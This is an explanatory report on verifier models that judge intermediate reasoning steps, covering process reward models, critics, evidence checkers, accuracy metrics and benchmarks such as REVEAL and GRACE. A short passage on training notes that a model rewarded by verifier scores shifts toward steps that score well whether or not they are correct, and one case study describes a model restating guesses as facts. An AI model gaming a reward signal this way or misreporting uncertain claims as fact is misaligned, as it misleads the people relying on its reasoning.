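# Verifier models for errors in intermediate reasoning steps: accuracy limits and failure modes

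## What step verifiers do and how their mistakes are counted

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually works through a hard question in writing before it answers. It writes a reasoning chain, a series of short statements that ends with the answer, with most statements building on earlier ones. A step verifier is a second model that judges each step in the chain as correct or wrong. Much of the early work on step verifiers dealt with school mathematics, but researchers now also apply them to olympiad proofs, encyclopedia questions and clinical cases. Developers use the verdicts to choose among several answers, to correct a chain while the model is still writing it, and to reward models in training. In each use, a verifier can fail by accepting a wrong step or by rejecting a correct one.

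### A right answer with two mistakes behind it

Suppose someone asks a model whether Mozart was alive when the French Revolution began, and the model writes:

1. The French Revolution began in 1789.
2. Mozart was born in 1765.
3. Mozart was born before 1789, so he was alive in 1789.
4. The answer is yes.

The answer is correct, since Mozart lived until 1791. But he was born in 1756, so step 2 is false. Step 3 does not follow from the earlier steps, because a person born before 1789 may also have died before then, as Bach did in 1750.

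Step 2 is a factual error and step 3 is a logical error, so they need different checks. A reader can check step 2 in any encyclopedia, but can reject step 3 without knowing anything about Mozart. Putting the correct birth year into step 2 would not fix step 3. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, separate unsupported premises from invalid inferences because the first may need new evidence and the second a corrected step. A verifier can assess only the written chain, which, they caution, is generated text and may not record how the model actually reached its answer.

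A correct answer doesn't show that the steps leading to it are correct, because a model can reach the same answer in many ways, some of which include mistakes that don't change it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example. A model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12, which is correct.

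Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics check solutions with correct final answers. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the percentages are dated, but the error rate rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

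### Three kinds of verifier

A process reward model (PRM) takes the question and the chain up to the step under judgement, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the usual form as

r = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ))

where x is the question, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is the trained network and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Users generally read r as the probability that step t is correct. Training needs a label y for each step, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss

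−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

A wrong step with a score of 0.9 adds about 2.3 to this loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Most labels come from human annotators or from sampled continuations, in which a model finishes the chain several times from a given step and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a newer source, the formal proof checker Lean.

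A critic is a general language model that is prompted to look for errors but has no special training for the task. It receives the question and the whole chain, and returns a written assessment with either a verdict on each step or the number of the first wrong one. Unlike an ordinary PRM, it can reason at length before giving a verdict, and a person can inspect its reasons. Some newer PRMs also write a critique first, then compute a score from the probability they assign to "yes" relative to "no".

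An evidence checker compares a step with a text, such as an encyclopedia passage, a patient record or a web search result. It usually gives one of three verdicts: the text supports the step, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers can train such a checker on human-labeled pairs of passages and claims, or prompt a general model to make the comparison. Yu and colleagues note that a true statement from outside a designated document is still unsupported by that document. When a checker searches the open web and finds nothing, the truth of the step remains unknown.

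The errors caught in the Mozart chain depend on the kind of verifier. An evidence checker given a biography should catch the wrong birth year. It may well pass step 3, because the biography supports the statement that Mozart was alive in 1789. The error in step 3 is the inference marked by "so", and a checker that compares statements with passages one at a time doesn't test whether one statement follows from another.

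### What the verdicts are for

Step verifiers were first used to choose among answers. A model writes many chains of reasoning for one question, the verifier scores each chain, and the system returns the answer from the highest-scoring one. A chain's score is commonly the product of its step scores, which can be read as the probability that every step is correct. The product penalises longer chains. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while twenty give 0.36. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this. Because only the ranking of the chains matters, scoring all of them equally harshly does little harm.

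A harsh verifier does more harm when its scores are used during generation, either to discard a poorly scored step and try another or to send the model back to rewrite it. The system may then abandon a sound line of reasoning because of a false alarm, and later steps build on any mistake the verifier misses. Early results were mixed. When Uesato and colleagues selected the best candidate after every step, the share of wrong final answers was one to two percentage points higher than when they selected among complete solutions.

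In training, the step scores serve as rewards, so the model shifts towards steps that score well, whether or not they are correct. If the verifier regularly passes a certain kind of wrong step, training can make that kind more frequent. Repeatedly missing one kind of error is therefore worse in training than making the same number of scattered mistakes.

### Where the idea came from

Two studies, whose models are now outdated, shaped later work in the field. In one, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer, with process supervision, which gives feedback on the steps. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. One version of the model learned from final answers, and another learned to imitate complete human solutions. Their final answers were wrong about equally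 often, in 23.5% and 22.3% of cases respectively. Human raters then read the reasoning chains that had reached the right answer and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the first version and 11.4% of those from the second.

The study also trained reward models of both types, and here process supervision showed no clear advantage. The reward model trained on final answers agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, more often than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). A system that had imitated human solutions and then trained against an outcome-based reward model had the lowest rate of flawed chains in the study, 3.4%. Its process-based counterpart had a rate of 3.8%, but with 200 problems per system and raters who often disagreed, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Uesato and colleagues warned that the result might be specific to this kind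 of mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions to competition problems one step per line. Human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The team mostly gave them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because each of these had to contain a wrong step that the PRM had scored too highly. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

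For the test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and the PRM picked one solution per problem. Its choice had the right final answer on 78.2% of the problems. An outcome-supervised reward model and a plain majority vote both did worse, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 candidates per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome-supervised model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on quite different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, using the large PRM instead of human labellers. Process supervision gave better results than outcome supervision at every dataset size.

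The 78.2% is the share of problems with a correct final answer after selection, though people sometimes read it as the verifier's accuracy on steps. A PRM could reach that figure while passing many wrong steps, as long as chains with right answers still scored highest.

The human labels also contain errors, though it is uncertain how many. Labellers had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 75% of a set of screening problems. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) concludes from this that up to 25% of the labels may be wrong. But the 75% threshold was used to select labellers, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the finished dataset.

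### Misses, false flags and base rates

A miss is a wrong step that the verifier passes. A false flag is a correct step that it marks as wrong. Two rates describe how well a verifier avoids them:

error recall = wrong steps flagged ÷ all wrong steps

correct-step acceptance = correct steps passed ÷ all correct steps

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong. If it flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones, its error recall is 0.8 and its correct-step acceptance is 0.9.

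| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct steps | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All steps | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The verifier flags 135 steps, but only 40 of them, about 30%, contain a mistake. It flags four fifths of the wrong steps and only a tenth of the correct ones, but there are so many more correct steps that they account for the other 95 flags.

How far a user can trust a flag therefore depends on the base rate, the share of steps in the material that are wrong. This rate varies widely across real collections. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) reports 129 wrong steps in a sample of 1,152 from PRM800K's test problems, or 11.2%. The same hypothetical verifier would be right in about half of its flags on that sample. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected proofs of olympiad problems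 in which 780 of 1,860 steps (41.9%) are wrong, and about 85% of the verifier's flags on these would be right.

Part of this variation comes from labelling rules. Once a chain contains an error, it is debatable whether later steps are also wrong, because a calculation may be valid in itself but start from a wrong number. *ProcessBench* avoids the question by having verifiers identify only the earliest wrong step, or state that there is none, a task known as first-error localisation. Pandit and colleagues count every step that derives from a mistake as wrong, which raises the base rate of wrong steps.

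### Two summary scores

Most benchmarks compress error recall (R) and correct-step acceptance (A) into one figure. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

The verifier in the example scores 0.85. A verifier that passes every step has A = 1 and R = 0, so its balanced F1 is 0, although the ordinary average of A and R is 0.5. Zheng and colleagues use the same formula in *ProcessBench* and call it F1, but apply it to whole chains. A flawed chain counts as a success only if the verifier identifies the exact step where the first error occurs, so these scores are not comparable with scores for single steps.

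PRMScore comes from Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*. It combines two ordinary F1 scores, and Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, give each of them half the weight:

F1 for wrong steps = 2 × wrong steps flagged ÷ (all flags + all wrong steps)

F1 for correct steps = 2 × correct steps passed ÷ (all passes + all correct steps)

PRMScore = ½ × F1 for wrong steps + ½ × F1 for correct steps

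For the table above, the first is 80 ÷ 185, or 0.43, and the second is 1,710 ÷ 1,815, or 0.94, so the PRMScore is 0.69. If 500 of the 1,000 steps were wrong and the verifier were still as accurate on wrong steps and on correct steps as before, its PRMScore would rise to 0.85, but its balanced F1 would not change. A difference between PRMScores on two benchmarks may therefore come only from different proportions of wrong steps. A verifier that passes every step has a balanced F1 of 0, but it would still get a PRMScore of 0.49 on the original 1,000 steps.

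Neither figure shows whether a verifier is too lenient or too harsh. Swapping the values of A and R turns a lenient verifier into a harsh one but leaves balanced F1 unchanged.

The meaning of "positive" also varies between papers. Pandit and colleagues count a correct step as a positive, so their true positive rate is the correct-step acceptance rate in this report. Lightman and colleagues likewise use "false positive" for a wrong solution that the PRM rated as correct, which amounts to a miss. In *MedPRMBench*, the F1 for wrong steps takes wrong steps as the positive class, so a false positive is a false flag. Several authors also use "false positive" for any solution with a right answer but faulty reasoning. The terms "miss" and "false flag" avoid this ambiguity.

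### The threshold

A PRM scores each step, and a step counts as wrong if its score falls below a chosen threshold. Suppose three correct steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55, and two wrong steps score 0.6 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 flags the wrong step at 0.3 but misses the one at 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 flags both wrong steps but also falsely flags the correct step at 0.55. No threshold classifies all five steps correctly, because one correct step scores lower than one wrong step. Moving the threshold trades misses against false flags, and only a PRM that better separates correct steps from wrong ones can reduce both.

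A PRM's published miss rate depends on the threshold for calling a step wrong, which papers set in different ways. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they treated a step as wrong if the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%, because they had noticed that it favoured positive labels. For PRMs with raw scores, *ProcessBench* chose the threshold that worked best on grade-school problems and kept it for the olympiad ones. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.5.

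In the example of 1,000 steps, a less sensitive setting might flag 50% of the wrong steps and 1% of the correct ones. That would leave about 35 flags, 25 of them right. The change would help a person who has to check every flag, but not someone who relies on the verifier to keep errors out of a proof, because half of the wrong steps would now pass.

### From steps to whole chains

The chance of a false flag grows with the length of the chain. If the verifier flags 10% of correct steps, and each false flag is independent of the others, a correct ten-step chain has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of getting no flags. The verifier will wrongly flag at least one step in the other 65% of such chains. To lower that figure to 5%, the false-flag rate per step would have to fall to about 0.5%.

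The assumption that false flags are independent is probably a poor one. A verifier that misreads an unusual notation is likely to flag several steps in one chain and none in the next. With ten-step chains and a false flag on 10% of steps, the share of sound chains with at least one flag could be anywhere from 10%, if the flags always fell on all ten steps of a chain, to 100%, if each chain had exactly one. The per-step rate doesn't determine where in that range a verifier falls, so the share has to be counted directly on chains known to be sound. In *MedPRMBench*, which does this, a PRM trained on physician-reviewed labels had a clean-chain false alarm rate of 2.1%.

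## REVEAL: checking facts against supplied passages

In the Mozart chain, the wrong birth year and the faulty "so" needed different checks. If a benchmark labels each step only as correct or wrong, its scores don't show which check a verifier does badly. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced REVEAL, a dataset with separate labels for facts and logic. It tests the simplest form of factual checking, where someone else has already looked for the evidence. The verifier receives a step and a Wikipedia paragraph, and decides whether the paragraph supports the step.

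Three language models from 2022 and 2023 (Flan-PaLM, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2) wrote the chains in answer to questions from four collections. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated background knowledge. MuSiQue questions are about facts that take two look-ups to find. Sports Understanding questions are about whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and Fermi questions require rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The main part of REVEAL has 704 questions, 1,002 chains and 3,360 steps, counting each sentence as one step.

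### Four questions about each step

Annotators first decided whether each step was relevant to the question. An irrelevant step doesn't make a chain wrong, and 98.6% of the steps were relevant.

The annotators then sorted the steps by type. A factual step brings in knowledge that a reader would have to look up. A logical step only draws a conclusion from the question or from earlier steps. For steps that do both, the annotators checked the facts and the logic separately, each time assuming the other was correct.

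A separate model first rewrote each factual step so that it made sense on its own, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. A search program then retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs for the step, two by similarity of meaning and one by shared words. Annotators read the paragraphs one at a time and marked each as fully supporting the step, partially supporting it, contradicting it or giving no support. They stopped at the first paragraph that fully supported or contradicted the step. If all three gave no support, the step counted as unsupported.

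The last question was whether each logical step followed from what came before, on the assumption that every stated fact was true. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a chain about whether California or Texas has more people:

1. Texas has 39.53 million people.
2. California has 39.24 million people.
3. So Texas has the larger population.
4. The answer is Texas.

Step 1 is false, since Texas has only about 30 million people, and this error makes the final answer wrong. But step 3 is a valid inference, because 39.53 is more than 39.24, so a verifier that rejected it for its logic would be wrong. The chain only needs a correct number in step 1, after which the same comparison gives California.

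The rule covers only false facts. When a logical step was invalid, the annotators left the logic of later steps undefined. REVEAL therefore treats steps after an error differently from both *ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify*.

### How far the annotators agreed

Five people labelled each step for each task, and a step took them five to ten minutes. Their agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of it, is

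alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

so it is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. It was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones.

Jacovi and colleagues excluded every chain with a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label. This removed 224 chains, or 18%, and the sizes given above exclude them. They then looked for the causes of disagreement in 199 of the excluded factual steps. About a quarter involved general knowledge that some annotators applied and others didn't. For example, annotators could disagree about whether a paragraph describing an animal's prey supports the statement that the animal is a predator. Nearly another quarter concerned whether a step had partial support or none. Other disputes concerned specialist knowledge, rounded numbers and dates.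 Some annotators accepted "Maradona is a soccer player" based on a paragraph about a former footballer, while others objected to the present tense.

The benchmark's labels combine the judgments of five people, who can be much more reliable as a group than individually, and an alpha of 0.49 doesn't limit a verifier to 49% accuracy. For example, if two labels are equally common and each annotator independently picks the right one 85% of the time, alpha is 0.49, but the majority of five is right about 97% of the time.

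The real ceiling is probably lower, because annotators don't err independently. If they disagree about how much general knowledge a checker may use, the majority label only reflects the more popular view, and a verifier that takes the other view loses points without having made a mistake. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including 100 from REVEAL. The team judged 10 of those 100 ambiguous, even though REVEAL already excludes the most disputed chains. A verifier that got the other 90 right and matched the labels on half of the ambiguous ones would score 95%. Across all 14 benchmarks, 9.1% of the items were ambiguous and a further 6.7% had the wrong label. After the team removed the ambiguous items and corrected the wrong labels, a small checker called MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models. Differences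 of a few points between verifiers on such data therefore mean little.

### Scores on facts and on logic

Many evidence checkers are entailment models, which take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. To check a factual step, a developer supplies the paragraph as the premise and the step as the hypothesis. For a logical step, the developer uses the earlier steps as the premise instead.

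Jacovi and colleagues compared four critics with an 11-billion-parameter entailment model built on Google's T5. Three critics were the models that had written the chains, and the fourth was PaLM-2-L, a large Google model from 2023. The scores below are macro-F1, the plain average of each label's F1, out of 100. With two labels, this is the same calculation as PRMScore. The last column gives the F1 for wrong inferences alone.

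| Verifier | Supported or not | Supported, contradicted or neither | Logic | Wrong inferences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 | 37.1 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 | 64.9 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 47.1 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 32.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 | 33.8 |

The entailment model was the best at telling supported steps from the rest, although Flan-PaLM has about 50 times as many parameters. The entailment model had been trained for this task on collections of paired texts that included encyclopedia claims.

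Contradictions were harder for every verifier. The entailment model did especially badly, probably because it returns a single score for support, and a low score can mean either that the paragraph contradicts the step or that it doesn't address it. Only 6% of the pairs of steps and paragraphs were contradictions, so a few mistakes could change the results for contradictions a lot. These results still matter because contradiction is the only one of the three verdicts that gives a reason to think a step is false.

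On logic, the critics tended to judge steps correct. Their F1 on valid inferences was between 85 and 90, but about four fifths of the logical steps in the test were valid, so a verifier that passed every step would score 89 on valid inferences and zero on wrong ones. The paper's discussion puts the critics' F1 on wrong inferences at roughly 33 to 47%. That range fits the three older critics, but PaLM-2-L, the strongest critic, did much better, with 64.9% in the detailed results. The entailment model made the opposite error and rejected many valid inferences. It was trained to look for a text that backs a claim, and a conclusion usually goes beyond the wording of any earlier step.

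The models that wrote the chains failed more often on facts than on logic, the reverse of the verifiers. In 77.3% of the chains, at least one factual step lacked full support, while only 18.5% had an invalid inference. If a developer had used these verifiers to filter the chains, the errors that got through would have been disproportionately logical.

Jacovi and colleagues also tested two ways of judging a whole chain. In the first, the critic read the question, the chain and the evidence and gave one verdict. In the second, a program combined the critic's verdicts on each step and rejected the chain if any step failed. The second method was better for all four critics, raising macro-F1 from 61.9 to 76.4 for PaLM-2-L and from 35.6 to 71.9 for GPT-3.

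Because 200 of the 1,002 chains were fully correct, one can calculate misses and false flags from the published F1 scores. When PaLM-2-L gave a single verdict on each chain, it caught about 58% of the flawed chains and passed about 93% of the sound ones. When it judged each step separately, it caught about 80% and passed about 86%. Judging step by step roughly halved the misses but doubled the false flags, which is a good tradeoff when four in five chains are flawed, as they were here, but a worse one when most chains are sound.

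### Unsupported steps that were true

The 77.3% figure overstates how often the generators got facts wrong, because an unsupported step may still be true. Of all the factual steps, 38.6% were unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of these by hand, ten from each collection of questions, and found that 19 were false and 21 were true.

In 13 of the 21 true cases, the search had found a relevant paragraph, but the reader needed more knowledge to connect it to the step. For example, one paragraph supported the statement that the computer scientist Deborah Estrin belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, but only for a reader who knew the abbreviation ACM. In six cases, the paragraphs were irrelevant. One of these steps gave the dimensions of a king-size bed, which an ordinary web search confirmed. Another stated that cricketers don't kick field goals, which is true but unlikely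 to appear in an encyclopedia. Of the remaining two steps, one combined two claims, and the evidence covered only one of them. The other referred to a basketball player only as "Brown", so the search didn't find him.

A verifier that treated "unsupported" as "false" would have wrongly flagged 21 of these 40 steps, or 52.5%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 67%. REVEAL has 1,979 factual steps, of which about 760 are unsupported. If the sample is typical, roughly 400 of those are true. Annotators found full support for about 870 others. Even a checker that read every paragraph perfectly would therefore reject about 400 of some 1,270 true steps, or nearly a third, if it rejected everything that lacked support. Accepting every unsupported step would be no better, since 19 of the 40 were false.

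The verdict "unsupported" therefore has to stay separate, and how to treat it depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a step is true should look for more evidence, as some verifiers now do themselves. But if answers must come only from a particular document, a user can reject an unsupported step even if it is true. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) built the *GRACE* dataset for this second purpose. They point out that REVEAL's generators answered from memory and the search for evidence came afterwards, so a step may be unsupported only because the search missed the evidence. In *GRACE* the generators had the passages from the start, and a step that goes beyond them is an error by definition.

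Without supplied passages, a verifier has to rely on what it already knows. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models to label the steps of flawed chains as true or false with no evidence. On commonsense questions, the models labeled only 50% to 61% of the steps correctly under two prompting methods, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models know more, but the result suggests that a small model's memory is a poor way to settle the steps that a search leaves open.

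### Newer verifiers

The verifiers that Jacovi and colleagues tested are now outdated. Most newer results on REVEAL come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets that includes REVEAL but keeps only the question of whether a passage supports a claim. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports balanced accuracy, the average of error recall and correct-step acceptance, for a range of models. On the REVEAL items, Qwen3-32B got 90.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89.1, MiniCheck 88.0 and GPT-4o 86.5. Even Qwen3-4B, small enough to run on a laptop, got 89.5. Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on REVEAL*, an online table of results dated January 2026, lists GPT-5 first with a macro-F1 of 93.7, 1.5 points ahead of AlignScore-large, a small specialised checker.

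GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and MiniCheck all scored 96.7 on the 90 REVEAL items that Seo and colleagues kept after removing the ambiguous ones. One item is worth about 1.1 points, so the set is no longer useful for ranking good verifiers. GPT-4o also had an advantage, because the team chose which items to review based on where four models, including GPT-4o, disagreed with the original labels.

These scores can't be compared with the 88.4 from 2024 to measure progress, because the samples and measures differ. They show that the best verifiers now make few mistakes on REVEAL's easiest task, and that a large model has little advantage over a small checker. They don't measure performance on contradictions or logic.

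The task may also be easier than the scores suggest. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for about 30,000 items from LLM-AggreFact and classified the methods it used. It mostly matched the claim to a sentence in the document, and seldom had to combine several sentences or check a sequence of steps. They kept only the items on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the official label, which probably removed many of the harder ones. The methods varied widely between the source datasets, so the overall pattern may not hold for REVEAL. In one set of news summaries, about half the items required combining several pieces of information.

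A checker that relies on this kind of matching may pass a false claim because it shares many words with the document, or reject a true one because the wording differs. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the document gives the boiling point of water as 212F and the claim gives it as 100C. MiniCheck classified the claim as unsupported. A much smaller model, which Rao and Callison-Burch had trained to reason in writing before answering, converted the units and accepted the claim, but one step of its reasoning wrongly stated that 100C is equivalent to 100F.

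*GRACE* is a harder and more recent test. Its test set has 437 chains with 2,044 steps. Pham and colleagues chose chains on which three language models had disagreed, and human annotators then labelled every step. The annotators' agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, like alpha, but compares annotators in pairs. This is much higher than in REVEAL, perhaps because the annotators worked from a fixed set of passages and chose between only two verdicts. One part of the dataset has questions about Wikipedia passages, where nearly all the errors are factual. The other has logic questions from professional and civil-service exams, where nearly all the errors are faulty inferences. The table gives each verifier's F1 for judging steps, averaged over the two sources in each part.

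| Verifier | Facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 37.3 |

The small models still clearly show the weakness on logic that Jacovi and colleagues found. In the large models it has shrunk or disappeared, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on inferences than on facts. Part of the small models' gap may be due to how F1 is calculated, because F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer, and wrong steps are rarer in the exam questions (about 30%, compared with 44% to 49%).

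Pham and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the mistakes. Their standard prompt described four kinds of error, with a different four for each part of the dataset. For example, the list for the Wikipedia questions included attaching a fact to the wrong person, and the list for the exam questions included drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow. Without these descriptions, Gemma's average score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. Showing the verifier one step at a time, with only the earlier steps for context, raised Qwen's score by one point but lowered Gemma's by ten. The advantage of step-by-step verdicts in REVEAL therefore doesn't seem to require a separate request for each step, as long as the verifier must give a verdict on each one.

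Training helped the small models most. Fine-tuning on 6,915 chains, with labels that at least two of the three judging models had agreed on, raised Qwen3-8B's average from 49.6 to 71.2 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 45.8 to 66.0. Llama's gain was uneven, as it reached 77.4 on facts, level with Gemma, but only 55.2 on inferences.

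## Verifiers that search for their own evidence

REVEAL supplies a paragraph of evidence with every factual step. In most real uses nobody has looked for evidence in advance, so a verifier has to judge the step from what it learned in training or find the evidence itself. Searching can settle steps that the verifier couldn't judge from training alone, but it adds stages to the check, each of which can go wrong.

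### The limits of memory

A verifier that relies on memory may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it checks. Both train largely on web text, so both can learn a wrong birth year that many pages repeat. If the verifier has also learned that Mozart was born in 1765, it will pass step 2 of the Mozart chain. Reasoning for longer is unlikely to help, because nothing else in the chain contradicts the date.

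A verifier that shares the generator's errors can perform much worse than its test scores suggest. Suppose a verifier passes 10% of false statements picked at random. If its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, it will pass about 10 of every 100 false statements the generator writes. But if 50 of those 100 are common errors that the verifier has also learned, it will pass those 50 and about 5 of the others, for a total of about 55.

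Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, measured a related kind of overlap. They asked two small open models factual questions and compared two families of methods for spotting wrong answers. The first uses signals from the answering model itself, such as its uncertainty about each word or whether it repeats the answer when asked again. The second retrieves Wikipedia passages and compares the answer with them. When one method misjudged an answer, another from the same family judged it correctly about 50% of the time on average, compared with 63% for a method from the other family.

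The published averages imply that a typical method was right in roughly two thirds of cases, so 63% is close to what unrelated errors would produce. The experiment compared checking methods, not the knowledge of different language models, so it is only indirect evidence about shared falsehoods. It does suggest that searching catches errors that a model's own signals don't reveal. As Su and colleagues point out, a model can repeat a falsehood from its training data with high confidence every time, and the first family of methods then can't detect the error.

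### From a step to a verdict

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, use the example of a model that has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. Suppose the model writes "It was launched in 1992, so the answer is 33." A verifier that searches would typically:

1. split off the factual claim, "It was launched in 1992";
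2. rewrite the claim so that it makes sense alone, as "The Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992";
3. search for evidence;
4. compare the claim with the pages it finds, which give the year as 1990;
5. decide that the claim is false.

The subtraction needs a separate logical check.

To split a chain into claims, a verifier must first recognise which sentences contain one. Chen and colleagues divided 13 long chains into 2,030 sentences, of which only 1,171 had anything to check. The others included plans and comments such as "This seems reasonable". Splitting can also hide doubt, because the verifier may receive a claim without the earlier sentence that qualified it. In one of their case studies, a model had to find how many at-bats a New York Yankees player had in 1977. It first gave some statistics from memory and marked them as uncertain, then later restated them as facts without having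 looked anything up.

A verifier that rewrites a claim can attach it to the wrong person. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) describes a benchmark question that asks where the painter of an allegory of Isabella d'Este died. The painter was Lorenzo Costa the Elder, but the benchmark's supporting passage is about his grandson, Lorenzo Costa the Younger. If a verifier shortens the name to "Lorenzo Costa", its search may return passages about either man, and a passage about the wrong one may seem to settle the claim.

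A failed search can lead the checker to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. In an example from Su and colleagues, a model correctly answered that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film about the Grinch. The search found no passage about Momsen, and the checker called the answer false. In another example, a model named the wrong composers for the theme of the television series *S.W.A.T.* The search again found nothing relevant, but the checker accepted the answer. The checker judged both answers correctly once the search found the right passages.

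The failed searches in these examples used only the question as the query. Adding the model's answer to the query gives the search engine more to match, such as Momsen's name. Across two answering models and six question sets, this improved a language-model checker's results in 9 of 12 tests, mostly by a small amount. It helped a smaller trained classifier in only 6 of 12. However, a query containing a false claim may bring up pages that repeat it.

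*PROBE*, a benchmark of 12,000 test cases, scores models separately on splitting text into claims, finding evidence, evaluating it and locating the error (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026). Here too, the models struggled mainly with finding evidence, and fine-tuning improved this considerably. All of them detected errors better when they worked through the stages than when they gave a single verdict. But the test cases come from summarisation, question answering and style transfer, not from reasoning chains. Summarisation and style transfer start from a source text, so finding evidence there probably means locating the right sentence in it, which is easier than searching the web.

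A verifier that has the right passage can still rely on a wrong one that shares a word with the question. In a case from Kwon and colleagues, a model checking its own steps on a question about Lake Eden relied on a passage about a hamlet called Eden, although the passage it needed was also among the ten it had received.

### Wrong facts on the way to an answer

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran the whole procedure on 2,000 short factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, answered each question 100 times. Half the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard trivia questions, and half from EntityQuestions, which asks for facts such as the author of a book or a person's spouse. The model reasoned in writing but couldn't search.

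A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then listed the factual statements in each chain, leaving out plans and fragments. Further passes removed statements that repeated the question or gave away the answer, so that only intermediate facts remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now with access to search, checked these facts one at a time. It labeled each fact correct, incorrect or unknown, or rejected it as impossible to understand without more context. Because Flash had also written the facts, it had to rely on the search results to expose any falsehood it had learned.

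The researchers checked 20 of the verdicts by hand, ten "correct" and ten "incorrect", and agreed with all of them. They put the checker's accuracy at about 100%, but with only ten checks per verdict, the error rate for either verdict could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. They discarded chains that stated no facts or included facts the checker couldn't settle.

They called a remaining chain clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was incorrect. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the clean chains and 26.4% of the hallucinated ones ended in the right answer. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

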